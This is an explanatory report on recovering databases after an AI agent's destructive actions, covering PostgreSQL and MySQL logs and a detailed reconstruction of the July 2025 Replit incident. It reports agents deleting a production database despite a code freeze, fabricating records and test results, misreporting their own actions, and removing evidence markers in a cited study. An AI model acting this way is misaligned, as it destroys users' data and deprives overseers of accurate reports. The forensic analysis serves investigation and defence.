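# Recovering the true state of databases and file systems after an AI agent's destructive actions

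## What an agent's actions change and which systems record it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that "accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world". An agent's language model only produces text. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, finds requests for action in that text and carries them out with tools, such as a command line, a browser or a database connection. The scaffolding then returns the tool's output to the model, which generates the next step. The agent can do whatever its tools have permission to do, which often includes deleting data.

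When an agent destroys data by mistake, the owner often hears about it from the agent, whose opinion on whether the data can be recovered may be wrong. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on recovery from agents' mistakes, cites the Replit deletion of July 2025, in which a rollback worked even though the agent had called it impossible. The systems an agent acts on keep their own records, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and people can often use these records to rebuild the data and measure the loss.

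### One command and the layers under it

In an invented example, a small shop keeps its customer list in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system, on a machine rented from a cloud provider. The `customers` table has 12,000 rows, 14 of which are test entries. The owner asks an agent to delete the test entries, and at 14:32 the agent sends the database the command `DELETE FROM customers;`. The command lacks a condition selecting only the test entries, so it applies to every row.

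The command begins in the application layer, where the whole event consists of a line of text and a short reply. The scaffolding passes the text to a client program, which sends it to the database under a user name and gets back the reply, `DELETE 12000`.

The command next reaches the database engine, the program that interprets it and changes the stored table. The engine keeps rows in data pages, which are blocks of 8,192 bytes. If a customer takes up 200 bytes, about 40 fit on a page and the table fills roughly 300 pages. PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming* explains that a DELETE leaves the old version of each row in place because other work in progress may still need to read it. New queries no longer return these rows, and a later cleanup, called a vacuum, frees their space. Had the agent sent `TRUNCATE customers;` instead, the engine would have removed the entire content of the table at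 once. New queries would return no rows after either command, but the prospects for recovering the data are quite different.

The file system sits below the engine and is the part of the operating system that organises a disk into files and folders. It tracks files, not the customer records inside them. PostgreSQL's *Glossary* describes a table as one or more physical files, each typically of up to a gigabyte, so the shop's customer table, at about 2.4 megabytes, fits in a single file. Right after the DELETE, the file is the same length, but some of its bytes have changed and its modification time is newer. The vacuum may then shorten the file, because it can return entirely free pages at the end of a table to the operating system, and all the pages in an emptied table are free.

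The disk reads and writes in sectors, commonly of 512 bytes, so each page covers 16 of them. PostgreSQL's *Reliability* describes several caches between the engine and permanent storage, with one in the operating system, perhaps one in the disk controller, and usually one in the drive itself. A change can therefore stay in memory for a while, and a raw copy of the disk taken during that time may lack the latest writes.

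The lowest layer is the cloud provider's storage system, which supplies the rented machine's virtual disk. Providers keep this storage separate from the control plane, the part of the service that creates, lists and deletes resources such as machines, disks and backups. The shop's DELETE reaches the storage system as a few hundred ordinary disk writes and doesn't involve the control plane. If the agent had instead deleted the whole disk through the provider's programming interface, the request would appear in the control plane's log (if the provider keeps one), but the database engine would not have recorded it.

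### The live state, the earlier state and the damage

The live state is what the systems hold now. The earlier state is what they held at a chosen moment, here the instant before the agent's command. The damage is the difference between them, excluding changes the owner wanted. The shop's damage is therefore 11,986 customer records, which leaves out the 14 test entries the owner wanted deleted.

Comparing the earlier state with the live one is harder when other people are also changing the data. If three people sign up at 14:40, the live table has three new rows, and restoring the earlier state without keeping them would destroy them. If the only available copy is from last night, the comparison mixes the agent's deletion with a day of legitimate changes. An investigator has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, and comparing two states can't do that by itself.

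The live state also doesn't reliably show how it came about. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes experiments that exposed agents to planted code, which left a marker file when it ran. In one trial, the model gpt-5.6-luna ran the code and then removed the marker; in another, it overwrote the marker with a summary of its task. Independent file system logs still held evidence that the code had run. In a trial where the planted code never ran, the agent happened to write its own report at the marker's location, so a check for a file there could have wrongly indicated that the code had run.

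A transaction is a group of database commands that succeed or fail as one unit. A commit makes a transaction final and its effects visible to others. Before the commit, a rollback undoes everything in the transaction. PostgreSQL's usual client programs commit a single command automatically unless told to wait, so the shop cannot roll back its command. A backup is a separate copy of data kept for restoring it. A snapshot is a preserved view of a disk, file system or database at one moment, and it may sit on the same storage as the original.

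In a database, "log" can refer to at least two things. The server log records events, such as failed logins, as readable text. The database writes each change to the write-ahead log, or WAL, before applying it to the stored data. After a crash, the engine reads the WAL in order and repeats any change that hadn't reached the data files.

### Tools for crashes, used as evidence

According to interdb.jp's *Write Ahead Logging (WAL)*, a guide to PostgreSQL's internals, the WAL was added in version 7.1 to reduce the effects of server crashes. It also made point-in-time recovery possible, which means rebuilding a database as it stood at a chosen moment from an older copy and the log of later changes. PostgreSQL is designed to survive power loss, operating system failure and hardware failure, but not to guard against a valid but mistaken command from an AI agent. Once the shop's DELETE commits,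 PostgreSQL preserves the deletion as reliably as it preserved the customer records. A replica, a second server that copies the first one's changes, will copy the deletion too.

Backups protect against an AI agent's errors as well as they protect against human ones. Vanlightly lists the standard foundations for recovery in data systems (journals of operations, versioned data, append-only logs and read-only backups) and stresses that these controls have to exist before the damage, since otherwise there may be nothing left to reverse.

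Because this evidence is a by-product of normal operation, the systems discard it once it has served its purpose. The engine can delete or reuse a WAL file after the changes in it have reached the data files, unless someone has arranged to keep copies. Old row versions last until a vacuum removes them. PostgreSQL normally starts vacuums automatically in response to update activity, so a mass deletion tends to trigger the vacuum that removes the old versions of the deleted rows. However, since version 9.4, PostgreSQL has preserved the number of the transaction that inserted each row, even after the database no longer needs it, "for possible forensic use". This number helps to date a surviving row but doesn't identify who deleted the others.

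By default, PostgreSQL's server log doesn't record statements that run without error, so a destructive command that succeeded won't appear in it. Each log line starts with only a time and a process number, though the user name and client address can be added. Microsoft's managed PostgreSQL service also leaves statement logging off by default.

A DELETE in PostgreSQL's statement log may have failed or been rolled back, because the server logs a statement when it starts running it. Bauman (2025), in *Doc update proposal for the note on log_statement*, asked PostgreSQL's developers to warn users, particularly auditors, about this, and Bruce Momjian, one of the developers, confirmed the behavior. The log can also omit statements that ran, because the server keeps running when it can't write to its log, for example when the disk is full. Another participant in the discussion thought it would be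 "overly harsh" to crash the server over that.

### Five questions to keep apart

After a destructive action, an investigator has to answer five questions:

1. What changed?
2. When did it change?
3. Whose action changed it?
4. What was the data before?
5. How much of it can someone still recover?

Evidence of what changed may not show who changed it or contain the data needed to reverse it. The text `DELETE FROM customers;`, together with proof that it committed, establishes what changed but doesn't include any customer's name. A dashboard that showed 12,000 customers at 14:30 is good evidence of the table's earlier size, but it can't be used to recover their addresses. A complete backup contains the missing data and can make the loss temporary, even if it remains unclear whether the agent, an employee or a faulty script was responsible.

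Who made a change is often the hardest thing to establish from the database alone. If the shop's website and the agent both connect as the user `shop_admin`, their actions look the same even in a detailed server log that includes user names, unless something else distinguishes them, such as the network address or the exact time.

### The agent's account and environment records

The agent's account is whatever the agent says in conversation about its actions and their effects, including confessions and apologies. An environment record is a trace of a change kept by the system that changed, such as a database log, a snapshot or a provider's log of requests. The model composes the agent's account, whereas the database writes its log as part of making the change.

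Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that an agent writes both its plan and its final report, while the scaffolding logs tool calls as they happen. That makes the log much better evidence of what the agent asked for than the plan or the report, but it isn't a record of what the database did. If the agent runs a script called `cleanup.py`, the log may show only that name and whatever the script printed.

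In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from ordinary use against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one example, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said this would ensure the tables existed. But its routine discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

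An agent's final report also omits most of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied more than 5,000 coding sessions and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven on average. Some omission is expected in a summary, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. It is more worrying for the shop that, when agents departed from their plans, their reports implied a sequence of actions closer to the plan than to what they had done. An agent that planned to remove 14 test entries but removed every entry might well report removing 14, although the study compared types of action and did not test whether claims about outcomes were true.

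These figures support only limited conclusions. Both studies draw on the same collection of coding sessions, SWE-chat, and few of those sessions involved anything like a lost database. Only 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands. A report with one bad claim can also be right about everything else. Still, the figures show that errors in agents' accounts are not unusual, so an investigator can suspect one without assuming malice.

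Some errors occur because an agent can't see, or misreads, the results of its actions. Ezell and colleagues note that an agent may be unable to observe all the logs from code it has run. Vanlightly describes how an agent's picture of the world drifts from the real state when it takes a failed command for a success and builds each later step on the mistake. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's epistemic state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the world state that its actions alter. Software can always rewind the epistemic state by cutting off the end of the context. Doing that to the shop's agent would remove the DELETE from the conversation, but the table would still be empty.

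An agent can also be wrong about its own actions and right about the environment, or the reverse. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counts the two kinds of error separately. Agents misstated their actions in 10.3% of the reports and the state of their local environment in 3.2%. Both figures depend on what agents chose to talk about and what users noticed, so they don't show how much more reliable claims about the environment are, if at all.

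### Which layer answers which question

In the shop example, the agent first reports that it has removed the test entries. When the owner objects, it says that it deleted every customer record at 14:32 and that the data cannot be recovered. The table below shows what each layer could contribute, assuming default database settings and a nightly backup stored with the provider.

| Layer | What changed | When | Whose action | Data before | Still recoverable |
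|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application (tool-call log) | The command and the reply `DELETE 12000` | Time of the call | The agent | No | No |
| Database engine (WAL and data pages) | Each deleted row | Order of changes and time of commit | A transaction number, but no person or agent | Old row versions, until the vacuum | Those versions, if someone acts in time |
| Database engine (server log) | Nothing by default | Nothing by default | Nothing by default | No | No |
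| File system | One altered file | Last modification only | The database program | Only with a snapshot | Only with a snapshot |
| Disk | Altered sectors | No | No | Perhaps leftover bytes | Uncertain |
| Cloud provider | No request to delete anything | No | No | Last night's backup | The backup, and the WAL since then if someone kept it |

The investigator can attribute the deletion to the agent by matching the tool call at 14:32, whose reply reported 12,000 rows, to a transaction in the WAL that deleted 12,000 rows at that time. The match supports the agent's confession about what it did, but not its claim that the data is permanently lost. Whether the data can be recovered depends on old row versions, snapshots and backups that the agent may never have looked for. If the tool-call log contains no request to list the provider's backups, and nobody gave the agent that information, the agent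 was guessing when it said the data was lost.

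## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit told Jason Lemkin that it had deleted his production database, which held the live data, and wrongly said that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit to build an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people who start software companies. Replit's users describe the software they want in ordinary language, and an AI agent writes and runs the code, a way of working that many call vibe coding.

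Most public information about the case comes from Lemkin's posts on X, his screenshots of the chat, and a reply from Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* calls the screenshots "chat receipts". They are good evidence of what the agent wrote, but that is still only the agent's account of what happened.

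### The trial and the code freeze

In *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, Gil reports that Lemkin began posting about the project on 11 July and hoped to have a working app in 30 days. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that by 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and that three and a half days of work had cost him $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

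Lemkin was also complaining about the agent. Gil writes that by day four it was overwriting the app without being asked, generating fake reports and adding fake entries to the database. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates day four to 13 July and day eight to 17 July. On day eight, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and had misreported the result of a unit test, a small automatic check on a piece of code.

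Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software without approval. Software teams usually enforce a freeze by withdrawing permissions, but Lemkin's consisted of instructions, including the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" in the project file `replit.md`. The agent could read that line but still had write access to the database.

SaaStr later explained that the app used one database for both development and production, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Any command the agent ran while testing therefore acted on the real contacts.

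### When the agent made the fictional records

According to the earliest evidence, the agent created about 4,000 fictional records before it deleted the database, but several reports describe the records as an attempt to hide the deletion. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) says that the agent deleted the database and fabricated data to cover up the error, and SFist (2025) gives the same order.

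The figure of 4,000 comes from a LinkedIn video in which Lemkin described a database full of fictional people. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes him as saying in the video that Replit's AI "was lying to me all weekend" and "finally admitted it lied on purpose". The article appeared on Monday 21 July, so readers would naturally take "all weekend" to mean the weekend that had just ended, after the deletion.

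However, SaaStr's summary of a podcast episode attributes nearly identical remarks to Lemkin, and 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025) dates that episode to 17 July. 20VC (2025) posted the YouTube version at 13:59 UTC, just before 7 a.m. in California. Lemkin's posts place the deletion at the end of that day, so he made the remarks before it. He was almost certainly talking about the weekend of 12 and 13 July, which fits Gil's report of invented people by day four.

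SaaStr's undated summary of the episode also mentions that the agent deleted Lemkin's entire database. The writer may have added this after the 17 July deletion, or the agent may have emptied a database earlier. Neither possibility implies that the fictional records came after the 17 July deletion.

The order matters for recovery because a rollback restores everything the database held at the chosen moment, including false entries. It's unclear how many of the 4,000 fictional people were in the production database by then. The agent counted 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies among the lost records, about 2,400 in all. If that count was complete, most of the fictional people must have been stored elsewhere or already removed.

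### The deletion and the agent's statements

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces an 18 July post in which Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had spent the previous day rewriting core pages of the app and had made them much better, and that the agent then "deleted our production database."

At first, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now appeared empty, which suggested that something had cleared the data in between. 80 Level quotes this message and a later one, in which the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when it saw the empty database.

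Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. The agent answered yes, repeating his wording almost exactly. Such an answer is weak evidence, since a model can agree with an accusation without having checked it. When Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it answered 95.

The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed all database versions. Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked. LatestLY's copy of that post is dated 18 July, while The Register dates it 19 July, perhaps because of a time difference. On either date, he had his data back within about two days.

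Masad replied publicly on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. The table below compares the agent's claims with evidence from outside the chat.

| Agent's claim | Evidence from outside the chat | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the database | Masad's statement that the agent deleted production data | Confirmed by Replit, though without a published log |
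| The loss was 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | SaaStr gives the same figures without saying where they come from | Plausible but unverified |
| It "panicked" | None | Database records can't test this |
| Rollback did not support databases | The rollback worked, and documentation from May 2025 described the feature | False |
| It had destroyed all database versions | The rollback restored an earlier version | False |

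Masad's statement is stronger evidence than the agent's confession because his company runs the platform and could look at its records. But he opens his post by saying that Replit had seen Lemkin's, and he doesn't say what else the company had examined by then.

After the rollback, anyone with access to the database could have checked the record counts in seconds, but The Register, Gil and Fortune all report the recovery without giving a count. The plus sign after 1,196 suggests the agent was repeating a rough figure from earlier in the session. The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although the app was about nine days old. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* describes the executive records as the product of months of curation, so "months of work" may fit the data better than the app.

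The agent said it "panicked". Investigators could use a log of its tool calls to check whether it found an empty table and then ran a command without asking, but not whether anything in the model resembled panic.

### The command that may not have done it

The command named in the agent's confession may not have deleted anything. `npm run` looks up a name in the project's configuration file and executes whatever command is listed there, so the name `db:push` alone isn't enough to determine what ran. The agent mentioned Drizzle, a tool for defining database tables in code, so the command was probably some form of Drizzle's `push`.

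Prisma, which makes a similar tool, explains that such commands update a database to match the schema (the definition of its tables and columns) recorded in the code. If the schema in the code no longer included the phone-number column in the shop's `customers` table, a push could remove the column and every number in it. Prisma adds that these commands are meant for development, though an agent may treat them as a good way to fix a problem.

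But the agent also wrote that it had thought the operation safe because Drizzle displayed the message "No changes detected". That message normally means that the schema in the code already matches the one in the database, so the push has nothing to do. The agent added that the database had appeared empty before it ran the command. Taken literally, its confession describes a harmless command run on a database that something else had already emptied.

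Several explanations are possible. An earlier command from the agent may have removed the rows but left the tables in place, which would explain both the empty results and Drizzle's message. The database may have looked empty only because a query was faulty, and the data may have been lost later. Or the agent may have misreported the order of events. Masad's statement supports the claim that the agent was responsible for the deletion, but it doesn't establish which command caused it.

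### Documentation that predated the deletion

Two months before the deletion, Replit announced a "time travel" feature in *May 16, 2025* (2025), a list of product changes. The feature was a way to recover from mistakes by moving through a project's history, but the announcement didn't specify whether that history included the database.

On 21 May, Soto (2025) explained in *Replit App History* that each entry in a project's history now captured the state of the database as well as the code. Soto was writing for Neon, which supplied Replit's PostgreSQL databases. To roll back, Replit replaced the current database with a branch, a version of the database as it stood at the checkpoint, which Neon created from its retained history. Neon typically kept this history for up to 7 days, and Lemkin needed to go back no more than about two.

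Emptying the tables did not destroy the earlier versions because Neon uses copy-on-write, which writes changed data to a new place and leaves the old version intact. The agent's deletion became the newest state in the history, and the older states were still stored.

Replit's own quick-start guide, as quoted by The Stack, also says that a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and discards later changes, including "any database changes and AI conversation context". The Stack published its article after the deletion, so the guide may have been worded differently on 17 July, but Soto's article shows that the feature was public knowledge by then.

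The agent's false claim that the database could not be rolled back continued to appear in coverage after the rollback had worked. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported on 23 July that the changes could not be rolled back, although it also quoted Masad on Replit's backups. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still described a deletion "without warning or rollback" when it covered Replit's fix. The OECD's entry refers to permanent data loss.

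### Who restored the data

Lemkin posted that the rollback worked. Gil writes that Lemkin retrieved the data himself, and Vanlightly also credits him with the rollback. Fortune reports that he recovered the data "manually", which could mean that he used the rollback feature by hand or rebuilt the records some other way.

Other accounts credit Replit with the recovery. Fast Company wrote that "Replit was able to recover Lemkin's data", as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. SFist reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. Masad wrote that the company had backups and offered "a one-click restore for your entire project state", which sounds like the feature Lemkin used.

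These versions are compatible if Lemkin pressed the button and Replit's systems carried out the rollback. That is the most likely reading, because his posts are the earliest evidence and mention the rollback. Staff may also have helped, since Masad said he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, 18 July. Whether they did matters because other customers can use the button whenever they like but can't count on help from staff.

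### Lying, hallucination or missing documentation

Lemkin wrote that the agent had "lied". According to SFist, Replit attributed the false claim about recovery to "hallucination", meaning the model produced a plausible statement with no basis in fact. SaaStr also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, and Masad said much the same.

The rollback shows that the agent's statements were false, but not why the agent made them, because all three explanations predict the same result from running it.

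Missing documentation is a good explanation for the agent's claim that rollback didn't support databases. Soto's article implies that Replit's earlier rollback feature covered only code, so the claim may have been out of date. The Stack reports that the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were released in May 2025, the same month as the new rollback feature, so they are very unlikely to have learned about it in training.

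The agent's other claim, that it had destroyed every version of the database, is harder to explain this way, because a manual wouldn't have described the state of this particular database. The agent could have inferred this from its belief that no rollback existed, or made it up.

The best evidence that the agent tried to conceal the deletion is its first message, which suggested that something unknown had cleared the data. But an agent that had lost track of its own actions could have written the same thing. Telling Lemkin that the data was gone for good made the agent's mistake look worse than it was, so that claim probably wasn't meant to hide the mistake. The agent's admission that it "lied on purpose" doesn't show concealment either. Lemkin was already quoting it on the podcast released on the morning of 17 July, so it can't refer to the rollback claim, which the agent made after the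 deletion.

In a later podcast, according to SaaStr, Lemkin said that Claude "lies" to make users happy, especially after being asked a third time. He told Fortune that if he had known this, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database and found that it was wrong.

### What Replit changed

In his post of 20 July, Masad said Replit had started rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases. He also promised a way to make the agent search Replit's documentation, and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, lists database separation among the features in a Replit post from May, but Lemkin's app still had one shared database in July.

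Under the new arrangement, the agent works on a development database while customers' data stays in a separate one. Replit launched this as a beta for new apps and planned to extend it to all users. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation and that a new database pane made the two databases easier to tell apart.

Separating the development and production databases would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss, because the same command would have reached only development data. But production data can still be at risk, and Replit warns in its current documentation that publishing an app with database changes can require careful planning to avoid data loss. Access to the documentation should also make the agent less likely to deny that rollback exists, though it would still have to check whether a given project has a usable checkpoint.

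On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another code freeze seconds after he posted that Replit couldn't enforce one. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

### What only a post-mortem could settle

Masad promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit's later post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, describes the checkpoint and rollback system, the separate databases and improvements to the agent. The post's list of safeguards is no substitute for a reconstruction of the deletion, which would have to match the agent's tool calls with the database's own log.

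An investigator would first establish the exact command, when it ran, and whether the database was already empty. If an earlier command had removed the rows, the agent would still be responsible, as it confessed, but its account of how the deletion happened would be wrong.

An investigator would also have to establish whether the rollback lost any changes made after the checkpoint. Soto explains that Replit saved checkpoints at events such as finishing a feature or deploying the app, so the last one before the deletion could have been minutes or hours old. The rollback would have removed anything that Lemkin or the agent had added since then, possibly including some of the pages they had rewritten that day. The rollback may also have lost nothing. Measuring the loss would mean comparing the restored checkpoint with the database as it stood just before the deletion. Neon's history typically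 went back no more than 7 days, so unless someone saved a copy, that state had probably expired by about 24 July.

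## Write-ahead logs: what a database records about each change

A Replit post-mortem would need PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, which gets an entry for each row that a DELETE removes and another when the deletion becomes final. The log exists for crash recovery, which explains what an investigator can find in it and what is missing.

### The write-ahead rule

A database keeps changed pages in memory for a while because writing each one to disk immediately would be slow. If the power fails before all of them are written, the disk may contain part of an unfinished transaction, or lack changes from a transaction that the database had already reported as complete.

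*ARIES*, a 1992 paper by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, described a recovery method that deals with both problems. Under its write-ahead rule, a changed page may not replace the older version on disk until the log entry describing the change is safely on disk. The database also may not treat a transaction as complete until all of its log entries, ending with a commit record, are on disk, though the changed pages can be written later. After a crash, the log therefore contains every change that could have reached the data files and every change from a committed transaction.

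Each log entry has a log sequence number (LSN), which is usually its address in the log. LSNs always increase, so they show the exact order of changes even when the timestamps are identical. The database also stamps each page with the LSN of the latest change to it. Suppose entries 101, 102 and 103 all change the same page, and after a crash the copy on disk is stamped 102. That copy already includes the first two changes, so the database reapplies only entry 103.

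Databases make checkpoints so that recovery doesn't have to start at the beginning of the log, which would take longer as the log grew. PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration* explains that at a checkpoint the server writes all changed pages to disk and adds a checkpoint record to the log, so recovery needs only the log from around that point onwards. These checkpoints are unrelated to the agent checkpoints that Replit saves for rollbacks.

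### Redo and undo

ARIES recovery repeats history by redoing every missing change, including those of transactions that never committed, and then undoes the uncommitted ones. Log entries therefore need information for both redoing and undoing a change. An entry might hold a field's values before and after the change, or just the operation, such as adding 5, which the database undoes by subtracting 5. The database also logs each undo step in what Mohan and colleagues call a compensation log record, so that it doesn't undo the same change twice if it crashes again during recovery.

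PostgreSQL only replays changes forwards. It doesn't need to undo anything from the log because, as the shop example showed, a DELETE leaves the old version of each row in the table and writes the deleting transaction's number into the row's header. If that transaction never commits, PostgreSQL ignores the number and queries still return the row.

PostgreSQL never uses the write-ahead log to bring back a deleted row, so by default the log entry for a deletion doesn't include the row's contents. This is inconvenient for investigators trying to work out what was deleted.

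### A DELETE of 1,206 rows in the log

Suppose an `executives` table holds 1,206 rows, the number the Replit agent gave Lemkin, and an agent runs `DELETE FROM executives;`. The other details here are invented because Replit hasn't published its log. At 40 rows to a page, as in the shop's table, the `executives` table fills 31 pages, with six rows on the last page.

PostgreSQL comes with a program that turns the log into readable text. PostgreSQL's *pg_waldump* describes it as mainly useful for debugging and education, but it can filter entries by table, page or transaction, which is what an investigator needs. For this deletion its output would look roughly like this, with some fields left out:

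```
Heap         len   59/8243  tx 74210  lsn 0/03A00100  DELETE off: 1  rel 1663/16384/16402 blk 0 FPW
Heap         len   54/54    tx 74210  lsn 0/03A02150  DELETE off: 2  rel 1663/16384/16402 blk 0
Heap         len   54/54    tx 74210  lsn 0/03A02188  DELETE off: 3  rel 1663/16384/16402 blk 0
   ... 1,202 more DELETE entries ...
Heap         len   54/54    tx 74210  lsn 0/03A4D110  DELETE off: 6  rel 1663/16384/16402 blk 30
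Transaction  len   34/34    tx 74210  lsn 0/03A4D148  COMMIT 2026-03-02 14:32:07 UTC
```

Each DELETE line records the deletion of one row. The number after `tx` identifies the transaction, and `blk` and `off` give the page and the row's position on it. The three numbers after `rel` identify the tablespace (a storage area), the database and the table's file. The log doesn't contain the name `executives`, so the investigator has to look up file 16402 in the database's catalog, the internal tables where PostgreSQL lists everything it stores.

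Counting the DELETE lines gives the exact size of the loss, which nobody outside Replit could determine for Lemkin's data. The COMMIT line proves that the deletion took effect. An agent's tool-call log can't always prove this, because inside a longer transaction the reply `DELETE 1206` arrives before the commit, and the agent or a dropped connection could still cancel the transaction. The write-ahead log would then contain the same 1,206 entries but no commit record for transaction 74210.

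The commit time comes from the server's clock, which could be wrong, but the order of entries doesn't depend on the clock. Each entry carries a checksum, so accidental damage to the log is easy to detect.

### TRUNCATE and DROP TABLE

TRUNCATE empties a table without scanning its rows. PostgreSQL creates a new, empty file for the table, changes the catalog to point to it, and discards the old file when the transaction commits. DROP TABLE removes the table's catalog entries and discards its file. In both cases, the commit record lists the files to remove, and the log has no entries for deleting individual rows from the table.

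| Command | Entries in the log | Number of rows lost | Old contents after the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | One per row, then a commit | Yes | In the table's pages until clean-up, and often in page images in the log |
| TRUNCATE | A new file, a catalog change, and a commit naming the old file | No | In disk space that the file system has marked as free |
| DROP TABLE | Catalog deletions and a commit naming the old file | No | In disk space that the file system has marked as free |

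A TRUNCATE looks much the same in the log whether the table had 12,000 rows or 12 million. An investigator who needs the number of lost rows must find it elsewhere, such as in a backup or an old report.

These differences could help settle whether `npm run db:push` destroyed Lemkin's data. A long run of DELETE entries committed before the push would mean an earlier command had emptied the tables. If the push itself had dropped and recreated tables, the log would record catalog changes and discarded files at that time.

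### What the log leaves out

The write-ahead log doesn't contain the SQL text. `DELETE FROM executives;` produces the same kind of entries as a DELETE whose condition matches every row, or a script that deletes the rows one at a time in one transaction. To find out whether the agent forgot a condition, an investigator needs the tool-call log or the server log.

The log also lacks the user name, the network address and the program behind the connection. The 1,206 deletions share a transaction number, but that number doesn't identify an agent, so attributing them to one still requires matching them with a tool call, as in the shop example. No setting would make the log record the reason for the deletion.

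Changing one setting can add some of the missing row contents to the log. According to PostgreSQL's *Write Ahead Log*, the default level of detail, `replica`, provides enough for archiving the log and running a copy of the server. A higher level, `logical`, adds the information other programs need to follow changes row by row. At that level, the entry for a deleted row normally includes its primary key, the column that uniquely identifies it, such as a customer number. The table's owner can also set PostgreSQL to log the complete old row. The log then contains every deleted name and address, but only if the owner changed both settings before the deletion.

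### Page images and dead rows

Even at default settings, an investigator can often find the deleted contents elsewhere in the log. The first entry in the example is 8,243 bytes long, compared with 54 for the next, and its line ends in `FPW`. The length and the `FPW` marker both show that the entry includes an image of the whole page.

PostgreSQL stores these images to guard against half-written pages. A power cut can leave a page partly old and partly new because disks write in blocks smaller than a page, according to training material from Postgres Pro, a company that sells its own version of the database. Replaying small changes onto such a page would make no sense, so the server logs a complete image of each page the first time it changes after a checkpoint, and recovery starts from that image.

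In the example, the DELETE was the first change to each of the 31 pages since the last checkpoint, so the log contains 31 page images. The image of the first page includes all 40 of its rows, one marked as deleted and 39 not yet marked. Together, the images contain the rows for all 1,206 executives and account for nearly four-fifths of the 315 kilobytes that the deletion adds to the log.

If someone had edited a page shortly before the deletion, the page's image would be with that earlier edit in the log. The investigator could start from that image and apply the later entries, because entries for new rows include the rows' contents. If page images are on, as they are by default, the log since the last checkpoint is enough to rebuild every page the DELETE touched. `pg_waldump` can save the images as files, but the investigator still has to decode the raw pages.

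Old row versions can also remain in the table itself, where they are known as dead rows once no transaction can see them. An administrator can read their raw bytes with `pageinspect`, an extension that comes with PostgreSQL. The administrator urgently needs to stop automatic vacuuming of that table before it removes the dead rows.

Even without vacuuming, an ordinary SELECT that reads a nearly full page may cause the server to clean up that page, after which `pageinspect` no longer shows the dead rows. An agent that checks the damage by counting the remaining rows could therefore make recovery harder. It is better to copy the files first and run queries on the copy.

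### MySQL's binary log

MySQL, another widely used open-source database, usually stores data with the InnoDB engine, which keeps a write-ahead log for crash recovery. The MySQL server also writes a separate binary log, mainly so that other servers can copy its changes.

Recent versions of MySQL turn on the binary log by default and use a row-based format, which records every column value of each deleted row. If the `executives` table had been in MySQL, the binary log would normally contain all 1,206 complete records, and the `mysqlbinlog` program could print them. The owner could then turn each record back into an INSERT and restore the table without a backup.

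MySQL keeps its binary log for 30 days by default, far longer than a busy PostgreSQL server keeps its log files. But administrators can shorten this period, log fewer columns or turn the log off, and a database user with enough privileges can turn it off for a single session. TRUNCATE and DROP TABLE are again much harder to recover from, because MySQL logs them as commands, without any row contents.

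### Experiments on recovering deleted rows

Some deleted rows may still be on the disk after the log is gone. Carving searches raw storage for recognisable patterns without relying on the file system or the database. *Database forensic analysis through internal structure carving* (Wagner, Rasin and Grier, 2015) describes a tool that could find and decode pages from eight database systems.

In one experiment, researchers loaded PostgreSQL with benchmark data on a rented cloud machine, shut it down and deleted its files. They then overwrote random 1-kilobyte pieces of the disk to imitate later use. The recovery tool retrieved 89.9% of about 416,000 table pages after 10% of the disk was overwritten, and 74.9% after 25%. Some smaller tables did worse, with only about 56% of the customer table recovered after 25% of the disk was overwritten. These results suggest that some data can be recovered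 after a DROP TABLE, but real programs don't write to a disk at random, and the owner can't control which records survive.

Wagner, Rasin and Grier (2016), in *Database image content explorer*, tested how long deleted rows last inside a table. They deleted 1,000 rows from each 20,000-row table, either scattered across the table or stored next to each other. They then inserted 2,000 new rows in Oracle and SQL Server. In PostgreSQL, they ran a command that reorganises the table, apparently an ordinary vacuum.

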